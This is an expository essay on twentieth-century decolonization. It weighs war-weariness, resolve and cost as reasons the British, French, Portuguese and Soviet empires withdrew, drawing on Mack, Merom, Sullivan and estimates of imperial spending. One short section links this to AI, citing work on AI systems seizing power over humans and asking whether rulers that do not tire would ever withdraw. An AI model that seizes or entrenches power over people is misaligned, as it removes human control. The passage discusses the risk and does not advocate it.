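# War-weariness, cost and the loss of imperial will in twentieth-century decolonization

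## Which empires withdrew, and what "loss of will" means

Decolonization is the end of one country's rule over foreign territories and the emergence of independent states in their place. Jansen and Osterhammel (2017), in *Decolonization*, date its core to 1945–1975, when several intercontinental empires dissolved at nearly the same time. In 1938 about 644 million people lived in colonies, protectorates and other dependencies. The United Nations now counts about 2 million, in seventeen territories, and not all of them are eager for full self-government, including the people of Gibraltar.

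Few policymakers expected this in 1945. Britain and France wanted to keep their empires. *Decolonization and Revolution* (Klose 2014) points out that they regarded them as their claim to equal rank with the United States and the Soviet Union and as a source of minerals for rebuilding at home. Officials who did talk about independence expected it to take decades. Some colonial experts accepted that rule in Asia was finished, but almost all thought it would last in Africa. By the mid-1960s, most of British and French Africa was independent.

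### Metropoles, colonies, protectorates and satellites

The metropole is the home country of an empire, whose government, taxpayers and soldiers sustain its rule over other territories. Britain was the metropole of India, and France of Algeria. The metropole claims sovereignty over a colony and governs it through its own officials. In a protectorate, such as French-ruled Morocco or Tunisia, a local ruler keeps the throne and some authority over internal affairs, while the metropole controls defence, foreign relations and often much else.

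Legal labels could be misleading. French law made Algeria part of France, although its Muslim majority lived under plainly colonial discrimination. Portugal called its African colonies "overseas provinces". These labels still had some political force, since a government that has told its citizens a territory is home soil will find it awkward to leave.

A satellite state is formally independent, but a stronger power limits what its government may do. The states of East Central Europe became Moscow's satellites after the Second World War. Klose calls them the "outer empire", to distinguish them from the "inner empire" of fifteen republics that made up the Soviet Union. Soviet troops were stationed in the satellites and intervened when one went beyond Moscow's limits, in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

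Historians disagree about whether the Soviet collapse belongs in this history. Klose treats it as a fourth phase of decolonization. Jansen and Osterhammel prefer to keep it separate because the Communist Party tied the elites of the republics together far more closely than any overseas empire had done, local people already held much of the power in the republics, and racism played hardly any part. These are good reasons for caution in comparing causes. But Moscow also had an army that could have kept holding territory, and it mostly chose not to use it, so the case bears on the question of will whether or not it counts as decolonization.

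The table lists the main withdrawals. Most of the dates follow Klose. Watts, in *The 'Wind of Change'*, writes that Britain dismantled most of its African empire between 1957 and 1965.

| Ruling power | Main withdrawals | Fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1947–1968 | India and Pakistan (1947); Burma, Ceylon and Palestine (1948); Ghana (1957); most other African colonies (by 1965); decision to leave the bases east of Suez (1968) | Wars in Malaya and Kenya; little in Ghana |
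| France, 1954–1962 | Indochina (1954); Morocco and Tunisia (1956); most colonies south of the Sahara (1960); Algeria (1962) | Major wars in Indochina from 1946 and Algeria from 1954 |
| Portugal, 1974–1975 | Guinea-Bissau (1974); Mozambique and Angola (1975) | Guerrilla wars in all three, the first from 1961 |
| Soviet Union, 1989–1991 | Afghanistan (1989); the satellite states (1989); the republics of the Union itself (1990–1991) | A long war in Afghanistan; limited use of troops in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius |

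The last British entry is the closure of military bases. In January 1968 the government announced that its forces would leave Southeast Asia and the Persian Gulf by the end of 1971. This belongs in the list if we see British power as a world system that included more than the formal colonies. Hack's *Unfinished Decolonisation and Globalisation* traces that view through the work of the historian John Darwin.

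### What it means to lose the will to rule

One explanation of these withdrawals is that the rulers left mostly because holding on was no longer worth it to them, not because anybody had beaten them. Jansen and Osterhammel describe a version of it called the "unburdening model". On this account, governments judged that their overseas positions had doubtful military value, drained the treasury, carried political risk, damaged their reputation abroad and were losing support at home. They then gave up these positions and turned to other priorities, such as Europe.

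Resolve, or will, is a ruling side's willingness to keep bearing the burdens of control. War-weariness is a narrower term for falling support for a continuing war among the public, soldiers or officials of a side that could still fight. A government can lose its resolve without war-weariness, because it may not be fighting a war. Military defeat is the loss of the physical ability to hold a territory by force, rather than a decision to stop trying.

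"Loss of will" is a vague phrase, and some of the people who used it had an interest in doing so. The political scientist Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, observed that soldiers invariably blamed the French failure in Algeria on the government's loss of political will, an explanation that cleared the army. He also complained that many writers had described war-weariness without analysing it. His own term was "political capability", meaning a government's ability to raise more troops and carry on fighting. In his account, leaders give in "because they have no choice", not because they have a change of heart. The human, economic and political costs of the war have turned the balance of forces at home against them.

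This differs considerably from the unburdening model, in which governments choose quite freely. A government may withdraw because it decides the colony is not worth the cost, or because it wants to stay but cannot get the conscripts, money or votes. An undefeated army goes home in both cases, so the outcome alone does not show which happened. But the two explanations imply different things about when rule is likely to end. A government that is weighing costs might stay if control became cheaper or the territory more valuable. One that has run out of political capability needs other people's cooperation, so cheaper control would help it only if those people cared mainly about the cost.

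"Loss of will" may also refer to different people in different empires. Voters could remove a government in Britain and France, but Portugal was a dictatorship until April 1974 and the Soviet Union had a single ruling party. In Arreguín-Toft's (2001) summary, Mack argues that frustrated publics force a withdrawal in democracies and rival elites do so in authoritarian states. Arreguín-Toft adds that this seems true of some conflicts but not others. For Portugal and the Soviet Union, officers and party leaders are a better starting point than opinion polls.

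### Three ways for rule to end

Japan is the clearest example of military defeat. Its colonial empire lasted from 1895 to 1945, and according to Jansen and Osterhammel, no national liberation movement managed to challenge it in that time. American military power destroyed the empire, and the government in Tokyo never had the opportunity to decide on a retreat, so loss of will does not explain its end.

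The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 looks similar but is harder to classify. The Viet Minh, the Vietnamese independence movement, destroyed a French garrison in a set-piece battle, and France left Indochina soon afterwards. Mack calculates, however, that only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina took part. That headcount does not reflect the quality of the lost units, but it suggests that France had the physical means to fight on. In his view, the battle destroyed the government's ability to mobilise more men, even though the United States was by then paying for most of the war. A lost battle may therefore end an empire through its effect at home, and on the strict definition Dien Bien Phu does not count as the military defeat of France.

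France withdrew from Algeria in 1962 although it was ahead militarily. During the Battle of Algiers, General Jacques Massu's troops broke up the city network of the independence movement, the National Liberation Front (FLN), and Mack writes that the FLN never regained the military initiative. France eventually had some 400,000 men in the country, but before leaving it granted the rebels everything they had demanded at the start. The methods Massu used to win, which included widespread torture, had helped to stir up opposition in France.

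Ghana became independent in 1957 with little fighting, after Britain handed authority in stages to local politicians led by Kwame Nkrumah. Klose attributes the readiness of Britain and France to reform in West Africa at least partly to the growing burden on their budgets. By this time, independence followed something of a routine in which Parliament in London passed a law, an envoy brought a letter of good wishes from the monarch, and soldiers lowered one flag and raised another.

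Calling such a transfer peaceful can obscure both the violence around it and the ruler's reasons for leaving. Britain left India in 1947 without fighting a war against Indian nationalists, but the partition at independence killed between 200,000 and a million people by Klose's figures and drove more than ten million from their homes. Where no war took place, it is also hard to know what the ruler was avoiding. Britain never tried to hold Ghana by force against a mass rebellion, so we cannot know when its resolve would have given way. It may have left because the colony no longer paid, or because it foresaw a rebellion and did not want to fight it. Both motives concern cost, but the second depends much more on the people who might have rebelled.

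Algeria is better evidence than Ghana that empires withdrew because they lost the will to stay, although Britain's exit from Ghana was smoother. France had used force in Algeria and largely succeeded, but it withdrew anyway.

### Home, colony and the wider world

Historians usually sort the causes of decolonization into three groups, which Klose calls metropolitan, peripheral and international. Metropolitan explanations start with pressure at home from budgets, conscription, party politics, and elites who come to see their country's future outside the empire. Peripheral explanations start in the colonies, with nationalist parties, strikes, civil disobedience and guerrilla war, and also with the local chiefs, clerks and soldiers who could withdraw the help every colonial government relied on. International explanations focus on the two superpowers, the growing bloc of new Asian and African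 states, and the United Nations, whose General Assembly declared in December 1960 that all peoples had a right to self-determination.

Loss of will is one of the metropolitan explanations for decolonization, and its obvious weakness is that it can treat the end of empire as something Europeans did by themselves, with the colonized as onlookers. Thomas (2014), in *Europe, the War, and the Colonial World*, warns that giving undue influence to a failing capacity or will to rule leaves no room for the agency of colonized peoples. He disputes the common idea that the Second World War exhausted the imperial powers and that decolonization followed from this, pointing out that popular enthusiasm for empire in France and Portugal was stronger after 1945 than before.

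That fact is hard to reconcile with any account of steady decline. French resolve plainly did not hold until 1962, but the fact shows that France had resolve to lose. In Algeria, eight years of war with the FLN must explain much of that loss.

Historians still dispute how much weight each family deserves. Darwin, in *Britain and Decolonisation*, asks whether nationalism in the colonies or indifference in Britain was the key factor, and Watts reports that historians of British Africa continue to disagree. The question is hard to settle partly because the three families can be parts of one causal chain, as they were at the end of Dutch rule in Indonesia. After 1945 the Netherlands tried to retake the islands by force from a nationalist movement and failed. The United Nations and the United States pressed it to stop, and the United States threatened to cancel Dutch aid under the Marshall Plan,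 the American money helping to rebuild Western Europe. The Dutch began to withdraw in December 1949.

If the Indonesians had not resisted, there would have been no war for Washington to object to, but without that objection the Dutch might well have fought on for some years. The threat had force only because the Dutch government cared about recovery at home, which it could have without Indonesia. It had an exit option because it could give up control and remain safe and intact in Europe.

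The political scientist MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, combines the families in a similar way to explain why colonial powers won their wars against insurgents less often in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. He argues that the wars themselves had not fundamentally changed. Earlier rulers had strong political will, a tolerant international setting and plenty of local collaborators, which gave them time and resources to deal with a rebellion. Their successors had "apathetic publics, hostile superpowers, vanishing collaborators" and fewer options. Apathy differs from weariness, since people who never cared much about a colony may tolerate it while it is cheap and object once it becomes expensive.

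If the causes do form a chain, then a memorandum in which a minister complains that a colony costs too much is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that cost mattered to the decision, but not who made the colony so costly, which was often the colonized population. One can therefore accept that a failure of resolve came last in the sequence and still hold that resistance was the main cause of withdrawal.

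### Why the question comes up for AI

If past domination ended because the rulers tired of paying for it, then domination by rulers that do not tire might not end. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two sorts of ruler to which this worry applies: AI systems that seize power themselves, and a group of humans who use AI systems to seize power over everyone else. Writers on AI already draw on colonial history, but mostly on its beginnings. The economist Carvalho (2025) names colonialism's devastation of indigenous societies as the closest precedent for the worst outcome he considers. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares superintelligent AI to the British in Australia, where the settlers stayed, unlike the French army in Algeria.

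## Theories of why a stronger side gives up

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000 men, yet by 1954 it had nearly 200,000 there and was leaving. French weapons had not got worse, so relative strength explains the change poorly. Mack designed his 1975 theory for cases like this, in which a country with far more men and better equipment leaves without being defeated in the war as a whole.

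### Mack's argument

Mack starts from the fact that guerrillas in a colony cannot invade the metropole. Even if they destroy an entire expeditionary force, the government at home can send another if domestic politics allow it. Insurgents can therefore win only by destroying the government's political capability to wage war.

The two sides have unequal stakes, because one is fighting for survival or independence and the other for something it can live without. The war is total for people under occupation but limited for the metropole. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up about a quarter of one per cent of the US population. The occupier also gives rival groups a common enemy, and Mack thinks repression sometimes created a national unity that had not existed before.

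A limited war competes with a government's other goals. In a colonial war, people inevitably argue about whether to spend money on guns or welfare, which Britons did not do in 1940. Taxes and prices rise, the government may need a draft, and the people who bear these burdens cannot see why they should. Moral objections also spread more easily. Mack contrasts the lack of outrage in wartime Britain over the bombing of Dresden with the protests over American bombing in Vietnam. He explains the difference by arguing that people ask fewer questions about methods when they believe their own survival is at stake, not that the British were more callous.

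Insurgents can add to the stronger side's difficulties by drawing in more troops. An army that spreads out to control territory is vulnerable everywhere, but concentrating it leaves most of the country unguarded. Reinforcements would help in the field but raise the cost at home, and withdrawing some troops to calm opinion at home weakens the army's position in the field.

Eventually the country divides, and the division itself becomes a burden because it takes up political time that leaders wanted for other things. Mack thinks people tire at different rates, and the anti-war factions gain ground until the government cannot get what it needs. In the Tet offensive of 1968, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, the attackers suffered heavy losses. But the US government then refused its generals' request for another 200,000 men, the first such refusal of the war, although the military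 situation had worsened.

A ruler that wins quickly avoids division at home. Soviet troops crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 before a long war could cause division in Moscow. Most colonial conquests of the late nineteenth century were also short and met little opposition at home. The two exceptions Mack finds, the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–1922, were long and bitter, and both produced opposition in Britain.

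The theory is less convincing where Mack calls the outcome inevitable. He observes that the war was deeply divisive in every case where the insurgents won, but we cannot infer from this how often rulers have won divisive wars. His prediction about Northern Ireland also failed. In 1974 he thought the question for Britain was no longer whether to withdraw but when and how. Britain stayed, and the 1998 peace settlement left Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. Perhaps the costs never rose high enough, but to use that explanation Mack would need to specify the level at which a ruler withdraws.

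### Brutality, casualties and compliance

In Mack's account, almost any group that bears the costs of the war might turn against it. In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, Merom (2003) argues more specifically that democracies lose because they cannot escalate to the brutality that victory requires, and that a minority drawn largely from the educated middle class stops them. His main cases are France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon.

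His theory rests on a trade-off between casualties and brutality. An army can save its own soldiers' lives by using heavier, less discriminating force, or it can fight with restraint and lose more soldiers. The fewer casualties a society will tolerate, the more brutality it has to tolerate if the state is to win, and vice versa. When citizens reject both, the government turns to firepower as casualties mount, and reports of atrocities then reach home and strengthen the moral case against the war. If the government responds with lies and repression, its critics can also argue that the war threatens democracy.

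Merom thinks that neither moral objections nor worry about casualties is enough to stop a war alone. Moral critics are too few, and the state can appease people who worry only about casualties by fighting more brutally. He therefore emphasizes conscription, which makes the state dependent on the families it drafts from. In Vietnam, he argues, deferments at first protected the sons of the middle class. Protest grew as the risk to students grew, and weakened when President Nixon withdrew troops, although the bombing continued. This pattern gives his argument some support, but the withdrawals also made the war look as if it was ending, which might have calmed people who never faced the draft.

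Merom also objects to theories that rely on the insurgents' determination. Ancient rebels often faced extermination, so they should have been more determined than modern ones, yet they usually lost. Kurds and Tibetans have suffered at least as much as Algerians did and have not won independence. This objection is weaker against Mack's theory, which depends mainly on how little the ruler has at stake. But Rome could also have done without a distant province. Merom argues that the subjects of earlier empires did not care what their armies did to foreigners, so their rulers could be as brutal as they liked.

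Neither theory explains very well why governments begin wars and later decide that the losses and expense are too great. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan, in *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), argues that governments misjudge both beforehand, and that the error depends on what they are trying to achieve. An army can seize territory by brute force, and planners can estimate the losses and expense from the forces on each side. Other aims need the target's compliance, so the losses and expense depend on how much punishment the target will take before it obeys, which is much harder to know in advance.

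Sullivan's later figures fit this. According to *Patricia L. Sullivan*, the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of her research, major powers' interventions with brute-force aims lasted 15 months on average and 75 per cent succeeded, while those that needed compliance lasted 36 months and succeeded less than half the time. Colonial rule is mostly of the second type, because officials need people to pay taxes, turn up for work and obey the courts. A government that remembers how easily it conquered a colony may therefore badly underestimate the effort needed to keep it. In *Power play*, a University of Georgia article on her model, Sullivan agrees that a lack of resolve, the older explanation, plays some part.

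### A colony worth 5 and a colony worth 50

Suppose a colony is worth 5 units a year to its ruler. Holding it costs 3 units in the first year, and resistance raises the cost by 1 unit each year. The ruler compares the cost with the colony's value every year and leaves when the cost is higher.

| Year | Cost of holding | Net gain if holding is worth 5 | Net gain if holding is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
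| 1 | 3 | 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| 4 | 6 | −1 | 44 |
| 48 | 50 | −45 | 0 |
| 49 | 51 | −46 | −1 |

The first ruler leaves in year four without having lost a battle. In general, if holding the colony is worth *v* a year, and the cost starts at *c* and rises by *r* a year, the ruler leaves in the first year *t* when *c* + *r*(*t* − 1) is greater than *v*. If the ruler had expected the cost to stay at 3, it would have counted on a gain of 2 units every year, which is the kind of mistake Sullivan describes.

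If *v*, the value of holding on, rises to 50, the ruler stays until year 49, by which time it has paid 1,272 units instead of 12. This can happen without the colony becoming any richer, because *v* includes whatever the ruler would lose by leaving. A ruler with no exit option may lose its home, property and safety. If those are worth 45 units a year, a colony that yields only 5 is worth 50 to hold.

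According to Mack, French settlers in Algeria and white Rhodesians were loyal to the metropole until it seemed ready to abandon them, then tried to break away and rule alone. If settlers succeed, as the Rhodesians did in 1965, the war in his account becomes a struggle for survival on both sides, and most of the restraints on force disappear. Mack expected such regimes to be harder to defeat than the much stronger metropole.

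Settlers may have somewhere else to go. In a late note to his article, Mack records that the threat of a settler breakaway in Mozambique disappeared as large numbers of whites left for Portugal and South Africa. An opponent can also make leaving less dangerous. If a credible promise of safety reduced the value of holding on from 50 to 15, the ruler in the example would give up in year 14.

A ruler that values the colony highly may still be unable to meet the cost of holding it. If it can raise no more than 20 units a year, it runs out of means in year 19, when the cost reaches 21, and may then face military defeat. The ruler that values the colony at 5 never gets near this limit. Removing the exit option can therefore change how rule ends as well as when, since the ruler may fight until it is physically beaten.

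The example treats the ruler as one person, which Mack would reject. Suppose instead that three equally strong parties value the colony at 3, 5 and 12. The first wants to leave in year two and the second in year four, so by year four a majority favours withdrawal. The third would stay until year 11. If that party holds the government, its leaders lose office or give way in year four without changing their minds.

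### How to measure resolve without looking at the outcome

Merom calls it a "tautological trap" to explain a withdrawal by a loss of resolve and then cite the withdrawal as evidence of that loss. To avoid it, we need a measure of resolve that we could have taken before we knew who won.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tries to explain resolve by separating the situation from the person, according to NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk he gave. The situation includes the costs of fighting and the costs of backing down, such as a damaged reputation. People respond to those costs differently depending on their patience, attitude to risk, sense of honour and self-control, which researchers can measure separately. *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (Kertzer 2017) did so in experiments on public support for military interventions, and found that patience and attitudes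 to risk help explain why some costs of war weigh more heavily on some people.

Two rulers facing the same war may choose differently only because one is more patient. Suppose that in year four the ruler of the colony worth 5 units a year learns that it will win at the end of year six, after which the annual cost will fall back to 3 units for good. It must first accept losses of 1, 2 and 3 units, and will then gain 2 units every year. The ruler will stay if it values next year's unit at 90 per cent of this year's, but will leave if it values it at half.

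Kertzer's experiments asked members of the public about an intervention, so the results may not apply to people governing an empire, and the experiments cannot be run on past rulers such as the French cabinet of 1958. The best substitutes are records from before the outcome, such as refused requests for troops, votes on war budgets, desertions, and rulers' private statements about what losses would be too great. Mack recommended following one war through many intervals. If he is right, these signs should worsen before the withdrawal, even in wars where the army is not losing ground.

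*Dynamic Screening in International Crises* (Reich 2025) argues that a government may hold out because of strategic timing rather than stronger resolve. A cabinet that has already decided to leave might send more troops to get better terms. Private papers are therefore better evidence of a government's intentions than public commitments, although officials also write memoranda to win arguments.

Comparing many wars at once is difficult because they may have little in common. Mack criticized the statistical work of his day on these grounds. *Great Powers, Small Wars*, a review of Larisa Deriglazova's 2014 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, similarly criticizes her for comparing Britain's colonial wars with the American war in Iraq.

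### Did resolve fade, or did resisters break it?

In the example, the cost of holding the colony rises because people resist. Without resistance, it would stay at 3 and the ruler would never leave, so it seems odd to say that this ruler's will simply faded.

Mack would agree, since in his account insurgents must stay undefeated, be seen to be undefeated, and keep imposing costs. Yet he holds that internal dissent produced every withdrawal of this kind. He reconciles the two claims by treating the colony and the metropole as two fronts of the same war. Resistance in the colony creates costs, which become unbearable at a point determined by politics at home. He also argues that anti-war movements are a strategic resource for the insurgents, whatever their members intend.

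This explanation works well for Algeria or Vietnam, but it does not cover every withdrawal. Suppose nobody resists and the cost stays at 3, while the value of the colony falls from 5 by 1 unit a year because the ruler finds better uses for its money. The ruler again leaves in year four, but this time its resolve has faded. To tell the two cases apart, we have to find out whether costs were rising or the rulers were coming to value the colony less, though both can happen together.

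### Predictions for the later evidence

If Merom is right about conscription, support for a war should fall faster when the state drafts the sons of educated families than when it relies on volunteers, foreigners or local recruits. A fair test must compare wars with roughly equal casualties, since a war that needs a draft is usually also bigger.

The two theories disagree most clearly about dictatorships. Merom expects less democratic states to face fewer obstacles at home, and he thinks that when they do lose small wars, it is mostly for reasons of military power. Mack expects division under any regime, within the elite if not among the public. Before the coup of April 1974, he had described a split in Lisbon between defenders of the empire and modernisers who looked to Europe. Portugal and the Soviet Union are therefore hard for Merom to explain if their armies could have fought on.

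The theory of unequal stakes predicts that rulers will hold on longer where they believe they have more to lose. In 1968 Soviet leaders had reason to fear that reform in Czechoslovakia would spread to the other satellites and eventually to the Soviet Union. If stakes explain why Moscow gave up control of the satellites in 1989, its records should contain evidence that leaders feared this less by then, or that they thought preventing it would do them much more harm than before.

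If this theory is right, rulers with nowhere else to go will endure losses that would have made a metropole withdraw, and will use more force before they give in. Settlers with a foreign passport or relatives abroad will leave before the others. The theory would be weakened if rulers with nowhere to go gave up as readily as governments in London or Paris, unless their opponents had first offered them a safe way to stay.

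## Estimates of what empire cost the ruling countries

In the earlier example, a ruler left a colony worth 5 units a year once holding it cost more than that. To apply this to a real empire, historians need both the cost and the value. They have estimated the cost better than the value, but even their cost estimates depend heavily on what they count.

### Gross cost, net cost and who paid

Gross cost is everything the ruling country's government spends on its empire. Net cost subtracts what the colonies pay back and, in stricter versions, what the government would have spent even without an empire. That second amount can be large, because most imperial spending was military and countries without colonies also pay for armies.

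The best-known British estimate, Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback's *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), covers 1860–1912. According to Balachandran's 1990 review, *Imperialism*, they found that imperial defence cost each British resident just over £1 a year, about a fifth of savings. Assuming that Britain without an empire would have spent as much on defence as France and Germany did, they calculated that it would have saved £0.63 a head. Including subsidies, they put the total cost of empire at £0.71 a head. This rises to £0.95 if we add cheaper borrowing for the colonies and the services of the Crown Agents, who bought goods and placed loans for colonial governments.

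Balachandran doubts that France and Germany are the right comparison. Britain was an island that depended on ocean trade, so it needed an expensive navy with or without colonies. It also paid volunteers while the other two used conscripts, and he suggests that taxpayers may have accepted part of the extra cost to avoid a draft. The same reasoning implies that budgets understate the burden of a conscript army, because they record a soldier's low pay rather than what he could have earned as a civilian. Offer (1993), in *The British Empire, 1870–1914*, goes further and finds that British defence costs compared well with French and German ones.

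In 1988, Patrick O'Brien came to much the same view as Davis and Huttenback. *Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024) summarizes all three as holding that ordinary taxpayers before 1914 bore a heavy military burden for the benefit of the gentry and some London businessmen. O'Brien argued that France and Germany had no designs on British colonies, so Britain could safely have done without them. Balachandran replies that a Victorian policymaker could not have known this. If O'Brien was right about French and German intentions, the military spending was wasted in hindsight, but ministers may have had sensible reasons for it.

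The average cost per head also does not show who paid and who gained. Davis and Huttenback traced the shareholders of 260 companies and found that the upper classes and London businessmen were the keenest buyers of empire shares. The middle classes paid a disproportionate share of the taxes, while the elites received more in imperial subsidies than they paid. An empire can therefore lose money for the country as a whole and still benefit the people with the most influence over policy.

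Even investors did not always do well. In most sectors, empire companies earned more than others until the early 1880s and then fell behind, before slightly overtaking home companies in the last decade of the study. Most British capital went outside the empire. Davis and Huttenback (1982), in *The Political Economy of British Imperialism*, found that the empire was not a major recipient until the end of the period they studied.

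O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura (1998), in *Balance Sheets for the Acquisition, Retention and Loss of European Empires Overseas*, propose estimating an empire's value to the ruling country's whole economy by comparing trade, migration and investment with the empire to the same flows at home and with the rest of the world. In every European case with data, links with the rest of the world mattered far more than links with the empire. They conclude that empires were at best irrelevant to Europe's long-run growth under free trade, although Britain was more closely tied to its colonies than most. If they are right, the ruling countries had less to lose economically by leaving than many imperialists supposed.

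These British estimates stop around 1914, a generation before Britain left India. The historian Paul Kennedy thought they overstated the military cost, but he accepted that the argument about cost could be more valid for the 1930s, and even more so for the 1950s. Harold Macmillan's government made its own assessment in 1957.

### France's cheap empire and its expensive wars

Many scholars accepted Jacques Marseille's argument, in *Empire colonial et capitalisme français* (1984), that the empire was a financial burden on France. Working from trade figures, he noted that the French colonies, apart from Indochina, nearly always bought more abroad than they sold. Money had to come in to cover the difference, so he inferred that France was sending them large public and private transfers. He also thought that this capital would have earned more in France and that its absence had slowed the country's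 modernization.

A trade deficit shows that money came in, but not what it was for, so Cogneau and colleagues collected budgets and loan records. Trade deficits averaged 5.1 per cent of colonial GDP, while French civil subsidies came to only 1.5 per cent. The French military spent an estimated 6.7 per cent of colonial GDP inside the colonies, on soldiers' pay for example, which was enough on its own to cover the deficits. This estimate assumes that the army spent half of the military budget locally during the two independence wars and 75 or 90 per cent at other times. If it spent half throughout, the figure falls to 5.1 per cent, which still matches the average deficit.

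From 1833 to 1962, France spent an average of about 1.3 per cent of its GDP on the empire, and 82 per cent of this was military. The average is misleading because the cost was 0.6 per cent between the world wars and 3.2 per cent from 1946 to 1962. At the height of the wars in Indochina and Algeria, the empire took up to 16 per cent of central government spending. Algeria accounted for half the cost from 1833 to 1962, and Indochina for a fifth.

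Cogneau and colleagues reconstructed the Algerian figures for several years of the war by multiplying the number of soldiers by an estimated cost per soldier. There were 420,000 soldiers in 1957, at about 1.1 million old francs each, which implies an annual cost of about 460 billion francs. Between 1959 and 1961 there were up to 500,000, at 1.4 million each, which implies a peak of 700 billion a year. These estimates fit other evidence, including Algeria's balance of payments, but they are not an audited account of the war.

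This late increase in cost matters much more for explaining the end of the empire than the total since 1833. French rule was cheap for a century and became expensive mainly because people fought it. Civil spending also grew, partly in response to this resistance. France set up an investment fund for its colonies in 1946 and began a large development plan for Algeria in 1958. But civil subsidies never exceeded 4 per cent of central government spending, and American Marshall Plan grants paid for about 17 per cent of these subsidies between 1947 and 1952.

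West Africa cost the French taxpayer very little. In *The Black Man's Burden*, Huillery (2014) puts the cost at an average of 0.29 per cent of French public spending between 1844 and 1957, of which only 0.05 percentage points went on development. France supplied about 2 per cent of the colony's public revenue. In an earlier paper of the same name, Huillery (2009) arrived at 0.007 per cent, but counted only subsidies. Most of the difference between the two figures comes from military spending and central administration.

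That paper attributes the low cost to a law of 1900, which made the colonies pay nearly all their own running costs, including the salaries of the French officials who governed them. Governors, district administrators and their staffs accounted for about 20 per cent of local public spending.

These figures do not fully account for what France gained, because Cogneau and colleagues leave out the land that settlers seized and what they consumed in the colonies. They cite an estimate that in 1925 Europeans were 9 per cent of North Africa's population and received 49 per cent of its income. Algeria could therefore cost taxpayers in France heavily and still be worth a great deal to the settlers, who stood to lose this income if France left.

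### Portugal: 22 per cent or over 40 per cent?

The economist Ricardo Ferraz estimated in 2022 that Portugal's wars in Africa cost an average of 22 per cent of state spending and 3.1 per cent of GDP between 1961 and 1974. Pedro Lopes separately used the method of Cogneau and colleagues, who cite his calculation, and put colonial military spending at 3.5 per cent of GDP between 1960 and 1974. The two results are close, though their periods and definitions differ slightly.

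Other authors give much higher shares of the budget. *A guerra colonial* (Almeida 2013), a master's thesis by a veteran of the war, collects several. Of the historians it cites, Rui Ramos gives 29 per cent and Cabrita Mateus more than 40. The opposition politician Mário Soares gave 52 per cent for 1969, while an official table gives 19 per cent for that year. Almeida's own estimate is also more than 40 per cent, partly because he puts a soldier's average daily pay at 53 escudos, whereas the Army Ministry put it at 35.

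The estimates most likely differ because some include all military spending and others only the extra cost of the war. Even without a colonial war, Portugal would have kept an army, probably a costly one. A second article by Ferraz, *The Portuguese Military Expenditure from a Historical Perspective* (2022), shows that the military was the state's largest area of spending in almost every year between the First World War and the Colonial War. The estimates also depend on the denominator, since a war takes a larger share of the ordinary budget than of total spending.

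"Over 40 per cent" of state spending is easier to believe as the share that went to the military as a whole than as the share that went to the war. If 22 per cent of state spending was 3.1 per cent of GDP, total state spending was about 14 per cent of GDP. A war that took 40 per cent of that would have cost about 5.6 per cent of GDP, far more than either Ferraz or Lopes found.

Ferraz also found that war costs were positively associated with economic growth. Growth may have caused the spending rather than the reverse, because a growing economy brings in more tax that a government can spend on a war. The war also coincided with a boom across Western Europe, when Portuguese exports were rising and emigrants were sending money home. War orders may have helped some firms, but showing a net benefit would require knowing what the same money and men would have produced otherwise. The association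 is evidence against the idea that the war was wrecking the economy, though Portugal might have grown faster without it.

### Soviet subsidies hidden in prices

Much of the Soviet Union's support for its satellites came through favourable trade prices and so never appeared as spending. In *Soviet Subsidization of Trade with Eastern Europe* (1983), Michael Marrese and Jan Vaňous compared prices within the bloc with world prices. Moscow sold the satellites oil and raw materials for less than it could have got in the West, and bought their machinery for more than Western buyers would have paid. Marrese and Vaňous treated the difference as a subsidy given in exchange for loyalty and security. In *The Costs of the Soviet Empire* (1983), Charles Wolf and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, used a broader definition of cost that included trade subsidies, export credits, economic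 and military aid, covert activities and the war in Afghanistan.

Critics mostly disputed the prices used in the estimate. Few Western firms bought East European machinery, so Marrese and Vaňous had to estimate how far to mark it down for poor quality, and a smaller markdown gives a much smaller subsidy. Some of the subsidy may also have been unintended. From 1975, oil prices in the bloc followed the average world price over the previous five years, so they lagged behind when the world price jumped, whether or not Moscow intended a subsidy. These objections also affect the RAND total, because trade subsidies were a large part of it.

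### The figures on one scale

| Empire and period | Share of GDP | Share of state spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1833–1962 | 1.3% | – | Military, civil and administrative costs, without 1940–1945 |
| France, 1946–1962 | 3.2% | Up to 16% at the peak | The same |
| French West Africa | 0.09%, with Togo | 0.29% | Separate studies with different periods |
| Portugal, 1912–1974 | 2.45% | – | Same method as for France |
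| Portugal, 1961–1974 | 3.1% | 22% on average | War costs only |

The British figures do not fit this scale because they are in pounds per head and rest on a comparison with other countries' total defence spending. Cogneau and colleagues, by contrast, leave out almost all French naval spending because they could not divide it between France and the colonies. The Soviet estimates do not fit the scale either, because the share of national income they imply depends on the prices assumed and on whether the sum is in dollars or roubles.

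Empire cost France and Portugal similar shares of GDP, but it took up more of Portugal's budget because the Portuguese state was smaller. Portugal also had poor sanitation and widespread illiteracy at home, as Almeida points out, so the money had obvious other uses.

### What a bearable burden leaves open

These figures make it hard to argue that France or Portugal left because it could no longer pay. Both spent around 3 per cent of GDP on their empires for more than a decade while their economies grew, and either could in principle have continued. The cost may still have been politically unbearable, because the money had to come from the government budget, of which it was a much larger share than of GDP.

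Cost data also cannot show whether the expense influenced a decision. France gave up West Africa in 1960 but fought on until 1962 in Algeria, which was more expensive, so it was not simply getting rid of its most expensive colonies. One explanation is that Algeria, with its large settler population, was worth far more to the people who influenced French policy.

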